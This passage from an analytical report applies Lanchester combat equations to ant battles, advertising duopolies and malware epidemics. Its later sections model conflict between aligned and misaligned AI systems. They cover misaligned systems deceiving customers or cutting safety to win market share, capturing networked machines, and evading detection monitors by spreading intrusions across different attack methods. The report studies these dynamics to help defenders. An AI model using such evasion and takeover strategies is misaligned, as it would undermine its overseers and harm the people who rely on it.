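Crowding also limits the value of numbers in close combat. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons model this by making each target's risk of death proportional to r/(A + r), where r is the number of attackers per target and A sets how soon the benefit of extra attackers levels off. With A = 3, the risk reaches half its maximum at three attackers per target.

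These changes greatly reduce the value of numbers. A group outnumbered four to one needs fighters 16 times as effective to match its enemy under the square law, and four times as effective under the linear law. With crowding at A = 3, they must be about 7.4 times as effective. If effectiveness also protects the fighter, with λ = 2, the requirement drops to about 2.7 times. Individual strength then matters more than under the linear law, even though several attackers can still gang up on one enemy.

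The paper also explains how to measure α. The experimenter takes ants of the same size from two colonies, sets up fights at several starting ratios and counts the survivors. The right value of α is the one for which

(x0^α − x^α) / (y0^α − y^α)

comes out about the same in every fight.

Comparing short fights with long ones is another way to test the square law, which predicts that the advantage of numbers grows during a fight. When 100 ants meet 50 equally good ones, the law makes the smaller group twice as likely to suffer the first death. By the time the smaller group is wiped out, it has lost nearly four times as many ants as the larger one. If losses are no more lopsided in long fights than in short ones, the square law probably doesn't explain the larger group's success. The larger group may instead be winning because one ant holds an enemy still while another bites it.

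### Counting the dead

In *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, Plowes and Adams (2005) staged battles between groups of fire ants at different numerical ratios and counted the deaths. The results did not fit the square law. A group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, so outnumbering the enemy had little effect on how many ants a group lost for each one it killed.

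Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, did a similar experiment with termites from Costa Rica. They paired up six colonies and painted the workers' abdomens to tell the sides apart. Each pair of colonies fought three times at each of three ratios, 40 to 10, 25 to 25 and 10 to 40, making 27 battles in total. If two colonies fight equally well, a side of 40 facing 10 should lose only about one termite under the square law and ten under the linear law. Deaths from other causes could blur such a small difference, so the team also kept groups of 50 nestmates in separate dishes for 12 hours, and no more than two died.

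The larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. The team also filmed the battles and found that each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates nearby, which does not match the mechanism Lanchester assumed. An exponent between 1 and 2 can therefore result from teamwork as well as from the steady attrition of the smaller side.

In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) modeled teamwork with the equations chemists use for reactions. They studied two related ants in Tuscany, a native species (*Lasius paralienus*) and an invasive one (*Lasius neglectus*). The native is slightly larger and stronger in duels, but the invader is more aggressive and attacks in groups. The team never saw two natives attack the same invader. The model treats single ants as atoms and ants locked in combat as molecules. A native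 and an invader can form a pair, which a second and third invader can then join. At any time, a group can break up or one of its members can die.

To estimate the rates of the model's 15 reactions, the team filmed 20 one-hour fights of ten against ten and noted each time a group formed or changed. At the estimated rates, a native held by one invader would survive for weeks on average, compared with about a day if held by two and two to four hours if held by three. Survival time therefore fell more than proportionally as the number of attackers rose, at least up to three. The estimate for a single attacker is rough, since hardly any natives can have died that way in an hour.

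The team also ran five-hour battles at seven starting ratios, with five battles at each. They fitted this part of the model to the ten-against-ten battles and tested it on the others. The table shows average losses.

| Natives against invaders | Natives lost | Invaders lost | Invaders lost per native lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 against 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 against 11 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
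| 5 against 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 against 13 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 against 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 against 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Neither law fits these figures well. When the number of invaders rose from 10 to 15, the natives' exchange ratio became ten times worse. The linear law predicts no change, and the square law predicts that the ratio at the start of the fight would worsen by only a third. Against 10 invaders, five natives achieved a better ratio than 10 natives did, which is the opposite of what the square law predicts. Chance could explain much of this, because an average of 0.8 deaths over five battles means only four ants died.

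A clear advantage of the chemical model over Lanchester's equations is that the analyst does not have to choose an exponent, because the value of having more ants follows from how many can attack the same enemy and how quickly they kill it. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to estimate 15 rates instead of two.

### Changing the ground

If the advantage of numbers depends on how many fighters can reach one target, obstacles should reduce that advantage. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this prediction in a video game and then with real ants.

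In the game Age of Empires II, the researchers set strong soldiers called Teutonic Knights against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, a single Knight could beat a few Swordsmen but lost to five or more. The researchers' own account, *Ant warfare* (2023), reports that a small army of Knights could defeat up to 50 Swordsmen on open ground, but 60 surrounded and overwhelmed it. When water barriers funnelled the Swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine Knights could defeat up to 70.

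These results do not show which law applied on open ground, because under both the linear and the square law the ratio needed for an even match is the same at any scale. If one Knight is an even match for five Swordsmen, nine Knights are an even match for 45. But the results give a rough idea of how much the barriers changed the exponent. Nine Knights were an even match for between 50 and 60 Swordsmen on open ground, and the barriers probably raised that to between 70 and 80. If each Knight's individual advantage stayed the same, the exponent fell by roughly 10% to 20%, for example from 2 to between 1.6 and 1.8, which is not enough to turn the battle into a series of duels.

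For the real battles, the researchers used Australian meat ants, about 8 mm long, and invasive Argentine ants, about 2 mm long. The meat ant won every one-on-one fight, although ZME Science reports that the Argentine ant always started it. The researchers then pitted groups of 20 meat ants against between five and 200 Argentine ants in plastic containers. Some containers had bare floors, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor to form lanes.

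The meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. They lost more ants when they faced more enemies, but for the same number of kills they always lost fewer in the containers with lanes. Since all the Argentine ants died in both kinds of container, the lanes cannot have reduced the meat ants' losses simply by keeping the two sides apart.

Lymbery and colleagues conclude in their abstract that open ground favours numbers and complex ground favours strong soldiers. They do not mention the square law, and this result does not confirm it. A test of the law would have to measure how quickly meat-ant deaths increase with the number of Argentine ants. As long as the meat ants' losses are small, doubling the number of Argentine ants should roughly quadruple those losses under the square law and double them under the linear law.

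The lanes might also have helped a meat ant in a duel, for example by protecting its sides. That would raise its effectiveness without changing the exponent. Researchers could separate the two effects by staging duels in both kinds of container. They would need to time the duels or count injuries, because the meat ant wins every duel.

The finding may help explain why invasive ants do so well on disturbed land, where people have cleared the undergrowth and debris. *Ant warfare* suggests that putting natural debris back could help large native ants.

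### A few large fighters or many small ones

An ant colony has a limited amount of food for raising workers, so if it raises larger workers, it can raise fewer of them. The two sides in the meat-ant experiment did not have equal total mass. ZME Science puts a meat ant's mass at nearly 40 times that of an Argentine ant, so the 20 meat ants weighed almost four times as much as the 200 Argentine ants. Their victory therefore does not show that a colony should raise large workers. A worker 40 times as heavy would be the better use of food only if it were more than 40 times as effective under the linear law, or more than 1,600 times as effective under the square law.

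*Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes a fairer comparison using fire ants, whose workers vary widely in size. Colonies of equal total weight, made up of either a few large workers or many small ones, fought in open arenas and in tunnels. Large workers suffered heavier losses in the open, where several small ones could attack them at once. In the field, traps below ground caught more of the larger workers than traps on the surface. This fits the idea that size is a greater advantage in tunnels, although large workers may go underground for other reasons.

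The ant experiments suggest that whether a side does better with a few strong AI copies or many weak ones depends on where the copies will fight.

Narrow access can also hurt the side trying to protect people. If an intruder is inside a network that only a few aligned systems can enter at a time, the restrictions that usually keep attackers out would protect the intruder from the other aligned systems.

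## Lanchester models of competition for market share

Two separate traditions apply Lanchester's laws to business. One is a Japanese doctrine called Lanchester strategy, which covers where companies should compete and how they should divide their efforts. In the other, marketing researchers use an equation adapted from Lanchester's to study how advertising moves customers between two rival firms, and they have fitted it to sales records.

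### Lanchester strategy in Japan

According to CustomerThink, a website for business practitioners, the doctrine reached Japan in the 1950s, and the consultant Nobuo Taoka popularised it in the 1960s. The site's claim that Lanchester based his laws on vast studies of casualties is wrong.

The doctrine advises a weak company to pick a small market, such as one district or one product, and put everything it has into leading there. It advises a strong company to compete across the whole market and match whatever its smaller rivals try. A business book from Forest Publishing sets out separate strategies for the two and uses market share to tell them apart. Consultants often cite market shares of 26.1%, 41.7% and 73.9% as the levels at which a company can lead at all, lead securely and dominate. To justify such exact figures, they would need records from many markets showing that companies' prospects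 changed at those points.

Success stories cannot provide that evidence. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) quotes a Japanese sporting-goods retailer who was considering expanding to Osaka and Sapporo. A friend who taught the doctrine told him to secure his home base first, so he kept his first seven shops in Tokyo's Kanda district. He ended up with about 60% of the district's sporting-goods floor space and about 60% of its sporting-goods sales. CustomerThink's *How Canon used the New Lanchester Strategy to defeat Xerox* describes a similar plan in Britain, where Canon won 40% of the Scottish copier market before it attacked Rank Xerox in parts of England and finally in London. By then, Canon also had a better product and a larger sales force, either of which could explain its success.

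The Kanda figures don't suggest a square law. If sales depended on the square of floor space, a retailer with 60% of the space would have at least 69% of the sales, and more if several rivals shared the remainder. The linear law would give equal percentages of space and sales. But one district is weak evidence, and shops that sell more can also afford more space.

### The advertising model

The other tradition began with George Kimball, who had studied air combat with Morse. In *Some Industrial Applications of Military Operations Research Methods*, Kimball (1957) recalled that analysts who moved into industry after the war had hoped business problems would resemble military ones, but in hindsight he did not find the resemblance obvious.

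Let M be firm 1's share of the market, so that its only rival has 1 − M. The firms spend u and v on advertising, with effectiveness p and q. (These are not the exponents p and q of Bracken's model.) Firm 1's advertising wins over its rival's customers at the rate pu, so firm 1 gains pu(1 − M). The rival's advertising takes away qvM in the same way:

dM/dt = pu(1 − M) − qvM

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

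M = pu/(pu + qv)

If the two firms' advertising is equally effective and firm 1 does 70% of the spending, its market share settles at 70%. Its starting share affects only how long this takes, because the gap between the current share and the final one shrinks at the rate pu + qv. If that rate is 0.5 per year and firm 1 starts with half the market, it has about 58% after one year and 68% after five.

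Many researchers assume that advertising has diminishing returns. In *An empirical investigation of advertising strategies in a dynamic duopoly*, Chintagunta and Vilcassim (1992) made its effect proportional to the square root of spending. A firm that does 70% of the spending then settles at a market share of √0.7/(√0.7 + √0.3), or about 60%. *On Discrete-Time Approximations to Infinite Horizon Differential Games* (2021) keeps the simple equation but makes the cost of advertising proportional to its amount raised to the power 1.5. The same firm's share is then about 64%.

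These versions raise a firm's spending to different powers when calculating its strength. The exponent is 1 in the simple equation, 1/2 in the square-root version and 2/3 in the third. With an exponent of 2, by analogy with the square law, a firm with 70% of the spending would win 84% of the market. Richards and Patterson note in *Strategic Interaction with Multiple Tools* that researchers usually assume an exponent of 1/2. The 60% figure therefore comes from a convention rather than a measurement.

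The exponent also determines whether the Japanese advice to concentrate is sound. Suppose a rival spends one unit of money in each of two equal districts, and a challenger has only one unit in total. If the challenger puts everything into one district, it wins half the customers there, or 25% of the whole market, whatever the exponent. If it divides its money evenly, it wins 41% of the market with an exponent of 1/2, 33% with an exponent of 1, and 20% with an exponent of 2. Concentrating is therefore better only when the exponent is high.

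*A Competitive Advertising Model* (Mesak and Darrat, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about time, showing that constant spending beats alternating high and low spending if advertising has diminishing returns. A company may still have good reasons to start in one district, such as lower delivery costs or a rival that is slow to notice, but the advertising model leaves those out.

### Why neither firm has to disappear

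In the advertising model, customers who leave one firm join the other, so the two shares always add up to 100%, whereas casualties in battle leave the fight. As a firm grows, it has fewer of its rival's customers left to win and more of its own to lose. This pushes its share back towards a stable level, so a firm that does 10% of the spending can keep 10% of the customers indefinitely.

The equation is closest to the linear law for unaimed fire, with spending in place of ammunition. A firm that loses customers can keep advertising at the same rate until its money runs out.

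The market also has to stay the same size for one firm's gain to equal the other's loss. *Competitive advertising strategies and market-size dynamics* describes these models as suited to mature products in markets that typically do not grow. Mariel (1997), in *A Dynamic Model of Advertising Competition*, drops the fixed total and lets advertising both take sales from the rival and increase demand for both firms. If the effect on demand is strong, one firm's advertising can help the other.

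### Tests on real markets

Researchers have tested the model most often on Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Chintagunta and Vilcassim estimated it on the two firms' rivalry from 1968 to 1981 and calculated how much each should have spent on advertising to maximise its profit. They compared budgets fixed in advance, budgets that respond to current market share, and budgets set when each firm knows what its rival will spend. They aimed to find the best budgets under Lanchester's equation, not to test whether another equation would fit better.

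Erickson (1992), in *Empirical Analysis of Closed-Loop Duopoly Advertising Strategies*, studied the same two firms and the brewers Anheuser-Busch and Miller. Advertising budgets that respond to current market share explained the data better than budgets set in advance. This makes the effect of advertising harder to measure, because spending then depends on share as well as affecting it. Mariel warns that results which ignore this two-way influence are unreliable, and estimates the firms' budgets and sales together.

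Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, returned to Coca-Cola and Pepsi with data from 1968 to 1986. They used two versions of the equation. One was Chintagunta and Vilcassim's, and the other was a modification by Gerhard Sorger that allows for word of mouth by also taking the square roots of the two market shares:

dM/dt = p√u·√(1 − M) − q√v·√M

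With Sorger's change, a firm with 70% of the spending again ends up with 70% of the market if both firms' advertising is equally effective, even though each firm still gets diminishing returns.

When Maddux and colleagues fitted both versions to the real movements in share, the estimates implied that if both firms had spent the same amount, Coca-Cola's share would have settled at about 61% in Chintagunta and Vilcassim's version and about 54% in Sorger's. They also used changes in the firms' budgets to estimate how effective the firms seemed to believe their advertising was. Those estimates matched the actual shares less well, which suggests that other economic factors also affected the shares and that the real process was more complex than either equation.

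Tests in other industries have had mixed results. Mariel reports that Chintagunta and Jain applied a modified Lanchester model to pharmaceuticals, soft drinks, beer and detergents, and that a test for errors in the model's form did not reject it in any of them. But a model can pass such a test and still be worse than another, and the Lanchester model has done badly in direct comparisons with alternatives. *A duopolistic model of dynamic competitive advertising* (2001) reports that an extended model forecast market share more accurately.

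Richards and Patterson tested a Lanchester model on five years of monthly breakfast-cereal sales in the Baltimore and Washington area. Besides advertising, they included prices, spending on product development and the number of brands each firm sold. Their statistical tests rejected the Lanchester model but not their own, which starts from how consumers choose between products. The comparison somewhat favored their model because it explains a firm's share of spending partly by the quantities the firm and its rivals sold, which are closely related to that share. They also fixed the Lanchester exponent at 0.5, so a version with another exponent might have done better.

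In *Aggregate Advertising Models*, Little (1979) concluded that a structure based on Lanchester's fits some but not all of what researchers had observed. For example, they had observed that a product can keep some sales without advertising, but in the basic equation, a firm that stops advertising eventually loses every customer if its rival continues. Little also reported that the response to advertising sometimes follows an S-shaped curve, in which small budgets have little effect and larger ones suddenly have much more. The Lanchester model needs an exponent above 1 to produce this curve.

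Comparing firms' shares of advertising spending with their market shares could help identify the exponent. Hansen and Christensen, in *Share of Voice/Share of Market and Long-term Advertising Effects*, set out to support the theory that leading brands can spend less than their share of the market, while small brands have to spend more. With equal effectiveness, a firm with 70% of the market needs 84% of the spending to hold its position if the exponent is 1/2, but only 60% if the exponent is 2. Leading brands that hold their position while spending less than their market share would therefore be evidence for an exponent above 1. However, they might have better products, which would make their advertising more effective at any exponent. *The beer market and advertising expenditure*, which studied Finnish beer sales during a period without price competition between the larger brands, found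 that advertising effects varied.

### Economic rivalry between AI systems

If aligned and misaligned AI systems competed economically, they might sell services to the same people and companies. Spending would then include advertising and the compute that makes a service better or cheaper. With constant budgets and equal effectiveness, misaligned systems with 30% of the spending would keep 30% of the customers if the exponent were 1, and about 40% if it were 1/2. The aligned side would have no critical mass at which it won outright. If both sides doubled their spending, their shares would stay the same, since only the ratio of spending matters.

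Budgets would probably not stay constant, because each side could spend its income on more compute. Suppose both spend in proportion to their market share. With an exponent of 1, the advertising equation becomes

dM/dt = s(p − q)M(1 − M)

where s is the spending that the whole market's revenue would pay for. If the two sides are equally effective, a 70% share stays at 70%. If one is even slightly more effective, it gradually takes the whole market, however small it was at the start. A misaligned system might gain such an edge by deceiving customers or by saving money on safety.

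The table shows what happens with other exponents if both sides are equally effective.

| Exponent on spending | Final share from a constant 70% of spending | What happens to a 70% share if both sides reinvest their revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60% | It shrinks towards 50% |
| 1 | 70% | It stays at 70% |
| 2 | 84% | It grows towards 100% |

Reinvestment therefore makes a lead grow only if spending has increasing returns. With an exponent of 1/2 on spending, a side that is 20% more effective ends up with only 59% of the market.

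Lower costs could have the same effect as a higher exponent. In 1976 the consultancy BCG proposed a rule of thumb that a rivalry is stable only if the leader's market share is no more than about four times the smaller firm's. Beyond that ratio, the leader's greater experience lowers its costs so much that it earns large profits at prices where the smaller firm only breaks even, which leaves the smaller firm little reason to keep investing. AI providers could face a similar dynamic, since a larger provider can spread the cost of training a model over more customers. A 70/30 split is a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, so by this rule the smaller side could survive. But the rule is approximate and much older than the AI industry, and a misaligned system might keep investing at a loss if it prioritized influence over profit.

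Network effects, which make a service more attractive as more people use it, could also make a lead grow. Sorger's word-of-mouth version has a mild effect of this kind. A stronger one would make each side's effectiveness proportional to its share. If the exponent is 1 and both sides also reinvest their revenue, the aligned side gains customers whenever

pM > q(1 − M)

This has the same form as the linear law's condition for winning a battle. Misaligned systems with 30% of the market would need to be more than 2.3 times as effective as the rest to overtake them. Even with two mechanisms that favour the leader, a numerical advantage would matter less than under the square law, where they would need to be more than 5.4 times as effective. The network effect would also be weaker if customers could easily use several AI services at once.

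A legal ban could remove a competitor from the market no matter how much compute it had. If a government banned the misaligned systems from selling anything and enforced the ban, v would fall to zero and the aligned side's share would rise towards 100%. If a partial ban closed 80% of the market to misaligned systems, and the aligned side won 70% of the rest, the aligned side would have 94% overall.

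But regulators can exclude a system only after identifying it as misaligned. Until then, the system could compete as an ordinary provider, and its customers would have no reason to leave. It could even benefit from exclusion, for example by winning a government contract that shuts out aligned competitors.

A side that is losing market share could also keep growing if the market grew. If the misaligned systems' share fell from 40% to 30% while the market doubled, their revenue would rise by half, and they could buy more compute. Their market share would then be a poor measure of the danger they posed outside the market.

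To find the exponent for AI services, researchers would need cases in which one provider's compute changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a delay in building a data centre. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a provider's compute attracted its customers or was bought with their payments. They would also have to separate the compute a provider uses to improve its service from the compute it needs to serve existing customers.

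## Models of cyber conflict in which machines are captured

Published models of cyber conflict only partly represent capture, in which a machine that one side loses joins the other. They treat malware as an infection that spreads through a force and weakens it, but the infected machines stay on their owner's side.

### Epidemics joined to Lanchester's equations

The standard epidemic model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, sorts a population into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered members, who are immune. With k as the spread rate and g as the cure rate, the equations are

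dS/dt = −kSI

dI/dt = kSI − gI

dR/dt = gI

Infection requires contact between an infected and a susceptible member, so new cases are proportional to SI, just as losses from blind fire are proportional to xy. The infection grows while kS is greater than g and shrinks once too few susceptible members remain.

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, joined this model to Lanchester's. In their battle, both sides use gunfire, but only Y also uses malware. X's force consists of S vulnerable, I infected and R patched units, so x = S + I + R. An infected unit keeps fighting, but its effectiveness drops from a to a′. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, gives the equations, which amount to

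dy/dt = −a(S + R) − a′I

dS/dt = −kSI − hSR − by·S/x

dI/dt = kSI − hIR − by·I/x

dR/dt = hSR + hIR − by·R/x

The last term in each of the lower three lines divides Y's aimed fire among the three groups in proportion to their size. Malware destroys nothing, so X's total loss rate is still *by*, as in the square law.

The patch also spreads by contact, at the rate h. The number of infected units grows only while kS is greater than hR. Suppose that malware and patch spread equally fast among 1,000 machines, of which one is infected and 50 already have the patch. If battle losses are ignored, no more than about five machines are ever infected at once, because the patch starts on 50 times as many machines as the malware.

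Schramm and Gaver also give a rule for when an analyst needs to model the spread explicitly. If malware spreads much faster than the battle unfolds, it is enough to lower the force's effectiveness at the moment of the attack. If it spreads much more slowly, the battle ends before it matters. In Yildiz's version of the rule, the spread is too fast to need explicit modelling if

S0²·k·(a − a′) is much greater than 4ab·y0²

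and too slow to matter if the left side is much smaller.

This version probably contains a misprint, because the answer changes if one counts companies instead of soldiers. It also gives the wrong result for Yildiz's main example. The left side is about 400 and the right side 40,000, so the malware should be too slow to matter, but in his simulation a single infected unit decides the battle. Comparing the times directly is safer. If his rates are per day, the malware reaches half the vulnerable units in about a day and a half, while gunfire alone takes about a week to destroy half of either force.

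Schramm and Gaver then extend the model to a force divided by both physical position and network connections, using the example of a front and a rear echelon. Malware can reach units that enemy guns cannot, so if troops at the front depend on computers in the rear, malware can weaken them without infecting any of their own equipment. Drones that take instructions from AI copies in a distant data centre would have the same weakness.

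### What malware does to a battle

Yildiz starts with a simpler model that Schramm published in 2012, in which a cyber attack suddenly lowers one side's effectiveness. In his example, X and Y have 1,000 units each, with effectiveness of 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y. Without a cyber attack, X wins under the square law with 632 units left. The attack cuts X's effectiveness to 0.05 for the rest of the battle. By the square law, Y then wins if the attack happens while Y still has more than about 272 units.

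Yildiz adds the possibility of recovery. He finds that an attack costs X a strength of

(a − a′)(x1² − x2²)

where x1 and x2 are X's numbers when the attack begins and when X recovers. If the attack comes at the very start of the example, X can still win as long as it restores its systems before it has lost about a quarter of its units.

Halving the length of a short disruption roughly halves the damage, because x1² − x2² grows roughly in proportion to time over such a period. Yildiz overstates the benefit by concluding from this formula that the damage falls to a quarter.

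Yildiz also extends the epidemic model so that each side can infect the other. In his main example, each side starts with 1,000 units, 50 of them patched, and infected units lose nine-tenths of their effectiveness. Without malware, the battle is a draw. A single infected unit on one side gives the other side a clear victory, and starting with 50 or 500 infected units instead makes little difference.

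He then gives one side 13% more units and infects one unit on each side. The larger side wins easily, but it loses this advantage if its patch spreads 44% more slowly or if it starts with only 14 patched units. Making the malware in its force spread 160 times faster does not cancel the advantage, because the malware already reaches most units within a few days and extra speed saves the attacker little time. Slowing the patch has a larger effect, increasing the time it takes to reach half the force from about five days to about ten, ignoring battle losses.

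In *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, Draeger and Öttl (2018) let the exponents p and q vary, as in Bracken's equations, and let the gunfire, the malware attack and the patching start at different times. Because a defender would know little about a coming attack, they drew many scenarios at random instead of studying a few. Malware reversed the result of the battle in a significant fraction of them, and cyber capabilities tended to reduce the effect of conventional superiority. The attacker did not always do best with the most aggressive malware, or the defender with the earliest possible patching.

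The finding about early patching may partly come from a flaw in the equations, which apply the exponents separately to vulnerable, infected and patched units. With p = 1 and q = 0, which should give the square law, each group loses as many units as the whole force should. A force that has patched half its units then loses units twice as fast as one that has patched none. The flaw disappears if q is 1, but with any lower q the equations exaggerate the losses that result from patching.

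### When captured machines join the enemy

The equations in this subsection were derived for this report and do not appear in the published models above. They describe a conflict in which each side captures the other's machines and uses them to attack.

Suppose first that attackers can always find a target, so the number of machines a side captures depends only on its own numbers:

dx/dt = ax − by

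dy/dt = by − ax

The total number of machines stays the same. If ax is greater than by, X gains machines, which raises ax and lowers by, so the difference grows exponentially until X holds every machine. X therefore wins if ax0 is greater than by0. The linear law has the same condition for victory, but under that law a narrow winner is left with few units instead of all the machines.

If X has 70 machines and Y has 30, and each machine captures an enemy machine every 20 days on average, X takes all 100 in about nine days. If the machines instead destroyed each other at the same rate, as in the square law, X would also win in about nine days, but with 63 machines left. Whenever the two sides are equally effective, their shares of the surviving machines change over time in the same way in both models.

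The results differ when one side is more effective. If Y is four times as effective as X, X needs twice Y's numbers to match it under the square law and four times under capture. If only half of the captured machines are usable and the rest are lost, X needs about 2.9 times Y's numbers. Capture reduces the value of numbers relative to effectiveness because losses that a large force could normally absorb also strengthen the enemy.

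These equations assume that the last enemy machine is as easy to find as the first. Malware that tries addresses at random does not have that advantage, because many of its attempts reach machines its own side already holds. Captures then depend on contact between the two sides:

dx/dt = (a − b)xy

dy/dt = (b − a)xy

Here a and b are rates per pair of machines. The more effective side wins from any starting share, as in the economic model in which both sides reinvest their revenue. The starting share affects only how long this takes. If hostile machines are more effective and the ratio of hostile to friendly machines grows by about 10% a day, they grow from 30% of all machines to half in eight or nine days, or from 1% to half in about 46 days.

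A very small foothold can still fail by chance. If hostile machines are twice as effective, a single one has a 50% chance of being wiped out before it can establish itself. With ten, the chance that all are wiped out is about one in 1,000.

Patching can reverse the result because it gives the hostile machines fewer targets. If v is the share of X's machines that are still vulnerable, the random-contact equation becomes

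dy/dt = (bv − a)xy

The hostile machines lose ground as soon as v falls below a/b. If they are twice as effective as the defenders, X has to patch more than half of its machines, and if they are ten times as effective, more than 90%.

The attacker's peak share of the machines depends on how fast the defenders patch. Suppose each hostile machine captures about one machine a day at first, and the defenders retake and patch each one after about two days. If the attacker starts with 1% of the machines and the defenders patch 10% of the vulnerable ones each day, the attacker's share peaks at just under 4%. If they patch only 2% a day, it peaks at about 14%.

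Cleaning a machine without patching it is much less useful, because the attacker can capture it again. With the same rates and no patching, automatic cleaning after two days would leave the attacker with half of all machines indefinitely.

Patching also helps less if the attacker can tell which machines are vulnerable, because the attacker then wastes no attempts on the others. A patch fixes only the weakness it was written for. Yildiz assumes one vulnerability per unit, and Draeger and Öttl assume one type of malware. An AI system that kept finding new vulnerabilities would make patched machines vulnerable again, so the defenders would have to patch them again each time.

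### Staying hidden

Capturing more machines also makes an attacker easier to detect. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, model malware that spreads unnoticed until it infects one of a number of monitored machines and that machine detects it. Only then do the defenders begin to distribute a patch. With N machines, m of them monitored, the chance of detection in one round is

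1 − α^(Im/N)

where α is the chance that an infected monitored machine fails to notice. If the defenders monitor 100 of 1,000 machines and α is 0.9, malware on ten machines has a 10% chance of detection per round. Once it is on 100 machines, the chance is about 65%.

In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, Spey and Rogozinski (2024) model single intrusions instead of epidemics. They work for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy. In their model, an intruder moves through a network towards a target, and every defensive tool has a chance of detecting it at each time step. If the intruder is detected, the defenders can expel it, and it has to start again with a new method of attack.

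Some intrusions last for years. For an intruder to stay an average of two years, or 440 working days, defenders who check once a day must miss the intruder in 99.77% of checks. The small daily chance of detection adds up to about 20% after 100 working days, 63% after 440 and 90% after 1,000. Skilled intruders in the model never become safer over time, although CNA's *cyber combat model* (2024), an article about the work, reports that Spey had expected them to once they had survived the first few days.

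Spey and Rogozinski conclude that an intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defenders are at finding it. For an intrusion to last two years against five equally good tools, each tool can have only about one chance in 2,200 of detecting it per day. But the gap between hiding and finding depends partly on how often the defenders check. If they checked eight times a day, the same intrusion would imply a gap eight times as large.

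In this model, more intruders do not necessarily make an attack stronger, because defenders who neutralise a method of attack expel every intruder using it. Ten AI copies that broke into a network in the same way would have roughly ten times the daily chance of revealing the method, so they could expect to last about 44 working days instead of the 440 expected for a single copy. The attacker could avoid this form of correlated failure by using ten different methods, but would have to develop them.

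For defenders, the value of numbers roughly follows the linear law. As long as each tool's chance of detection is small, doubling the number of tools has the same effect as doubling their quality. Spey and Rogozinski point out that adding an eleventh tool helps no more than improving the existing ten by 10%, so training the staff who run them may be a better use of money.

They also find that intruders should ignore the enemy's cyber weapons and defensive tools and instead attack targets that matter outside the cyber conflict. They acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of the scoring, because the side with the most points wins and no side can lose points it has earned. But an enemy with two intruders and three methods of attack can do as much as one with 50 methods, so destroying spare methods achieves little. The advice might not apply to conflict between AI populations, where the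 computers running the enemy's copies could be the main target.

### How real networks differ

Most of these equations assume that any machine can reach any other with equal ease. Draeger and Öttl recognise that some units will be more vulnerable than others, but they keep the assumption because dropping it would add many parameters. Real networks have internal barriers. If a firewall divides 1,000 machines into ten groups of 100, an attacker with one foothold can take at most 100 machines until it finds a way through. The capture equations may then describe the fight inside each group fairly well but greatly overstate how fast the attacker takes the whole network.

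A few critical machines can have the opposite effect. If 1,000 computers install whatever one server sends them, an attacker who captures that server may gain all 1,000 almost at once. A model that only counts machines would give that server the same weight as any other computer. Yildiz notes that losing a central command or communications server could disable a force even if malware barely spread among its other units. Nguyen's *A Simultaneous Cyber-attack and a Missile Attack* models a similar case, in which malware in the command systems leaves a missile defence with less time and fewer chances to fire.

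Defenders can also disconnect. Yildiz suggests a model in which they reduce communication to a fraction T of its normal level. This multiplies the malware's spread rate, the patch's spread rate and the force's own firepower by T. Disconnecting gives defenders more time but does not change whether the infection grows, which still depends on whether kS is greater than hR. In practice, defenders can often do better by isolating only the suspect machines or by delivering the patch some other way.

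A machine that relies on a model in a distant data centre loses its AI when disconnected, but one with its own copy of the model can keep working offline. A hostile copy may also keep running on a disconnected machine, though it cannot capture other machines from there.

Attackers can also capture machines that belong to neither side. Yildiz outlines a model in which the attacker captures civilian computers and uses them in a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a target with messages. He gives no numerical results for it, but Kılıç later simulated such attacks using the mixed epidemic model in *Effects of a DDoS Attack on a Military Operation* (2018). Two AI populations could similarly compete for neutral machines, and the side that captured them faster could overtake a rival that started with more computing power.

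### Tests against incident data

These models are mostly untested against records of real incidents. Yildiz leaves that work to future research, Kılıç uses simulated data, and Schramm and Dimitrov compare their equations with simulations of the same process. Draeger and Öttl write that no real-world data were available for comparison. Instead, they check that their model behaves like a plain Lanchester model when there is no malware and like an epidemic model when there is no gunfire. This shows that they programmed the two halves correctly, but it doesn't show how malware and gunfire interact in a war.

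Spey and Rogozinski's model predicts that if the chance of detection is constant, intrusions become steadily rarer as their length increases. They compared this prediction with a public database of security incidents, grouping the intrusions by whether the database gave their length in days, weeks, months or years. The fits had R² values between 0.79 and 0.95.

But they fitted each group separately, and the fitted chance of detection is about 25% per day for intrusions recorded in days and about 31% per year for those recorded in years. A single constant chance cannot produce both. If some intruders are much harder to detect than others, most of those that survive the first weeks will be the hard ones, and the average daily chance of detection will fall over time. Spey's original expectation may therefore be right for intruders as a group, even if no individual intruder becomes safer.

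CNA also says that defenders catch most real intruders on the first day. The records used in the fit do not show this. About three-quarters of them gave the intrusion's length in months or years, but the analysis excluded intrusions measured in hours or less. The database also omits intruders who were never detected, so it probably understates how long the best ones last.

None of this tests the capture equations, which would require a record of how many machines each side held over time. The first pair of equations would fit better if captures rose with the attacker's numbers regardless of how many targets were left, and the random-contact pair would fit better if captures slowed as targets ran out. Logs from incidents involving AI agents could provide such records if they also showed when the defenders patched or disconnected machines.

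## What changes when losses can be replaced by new copies

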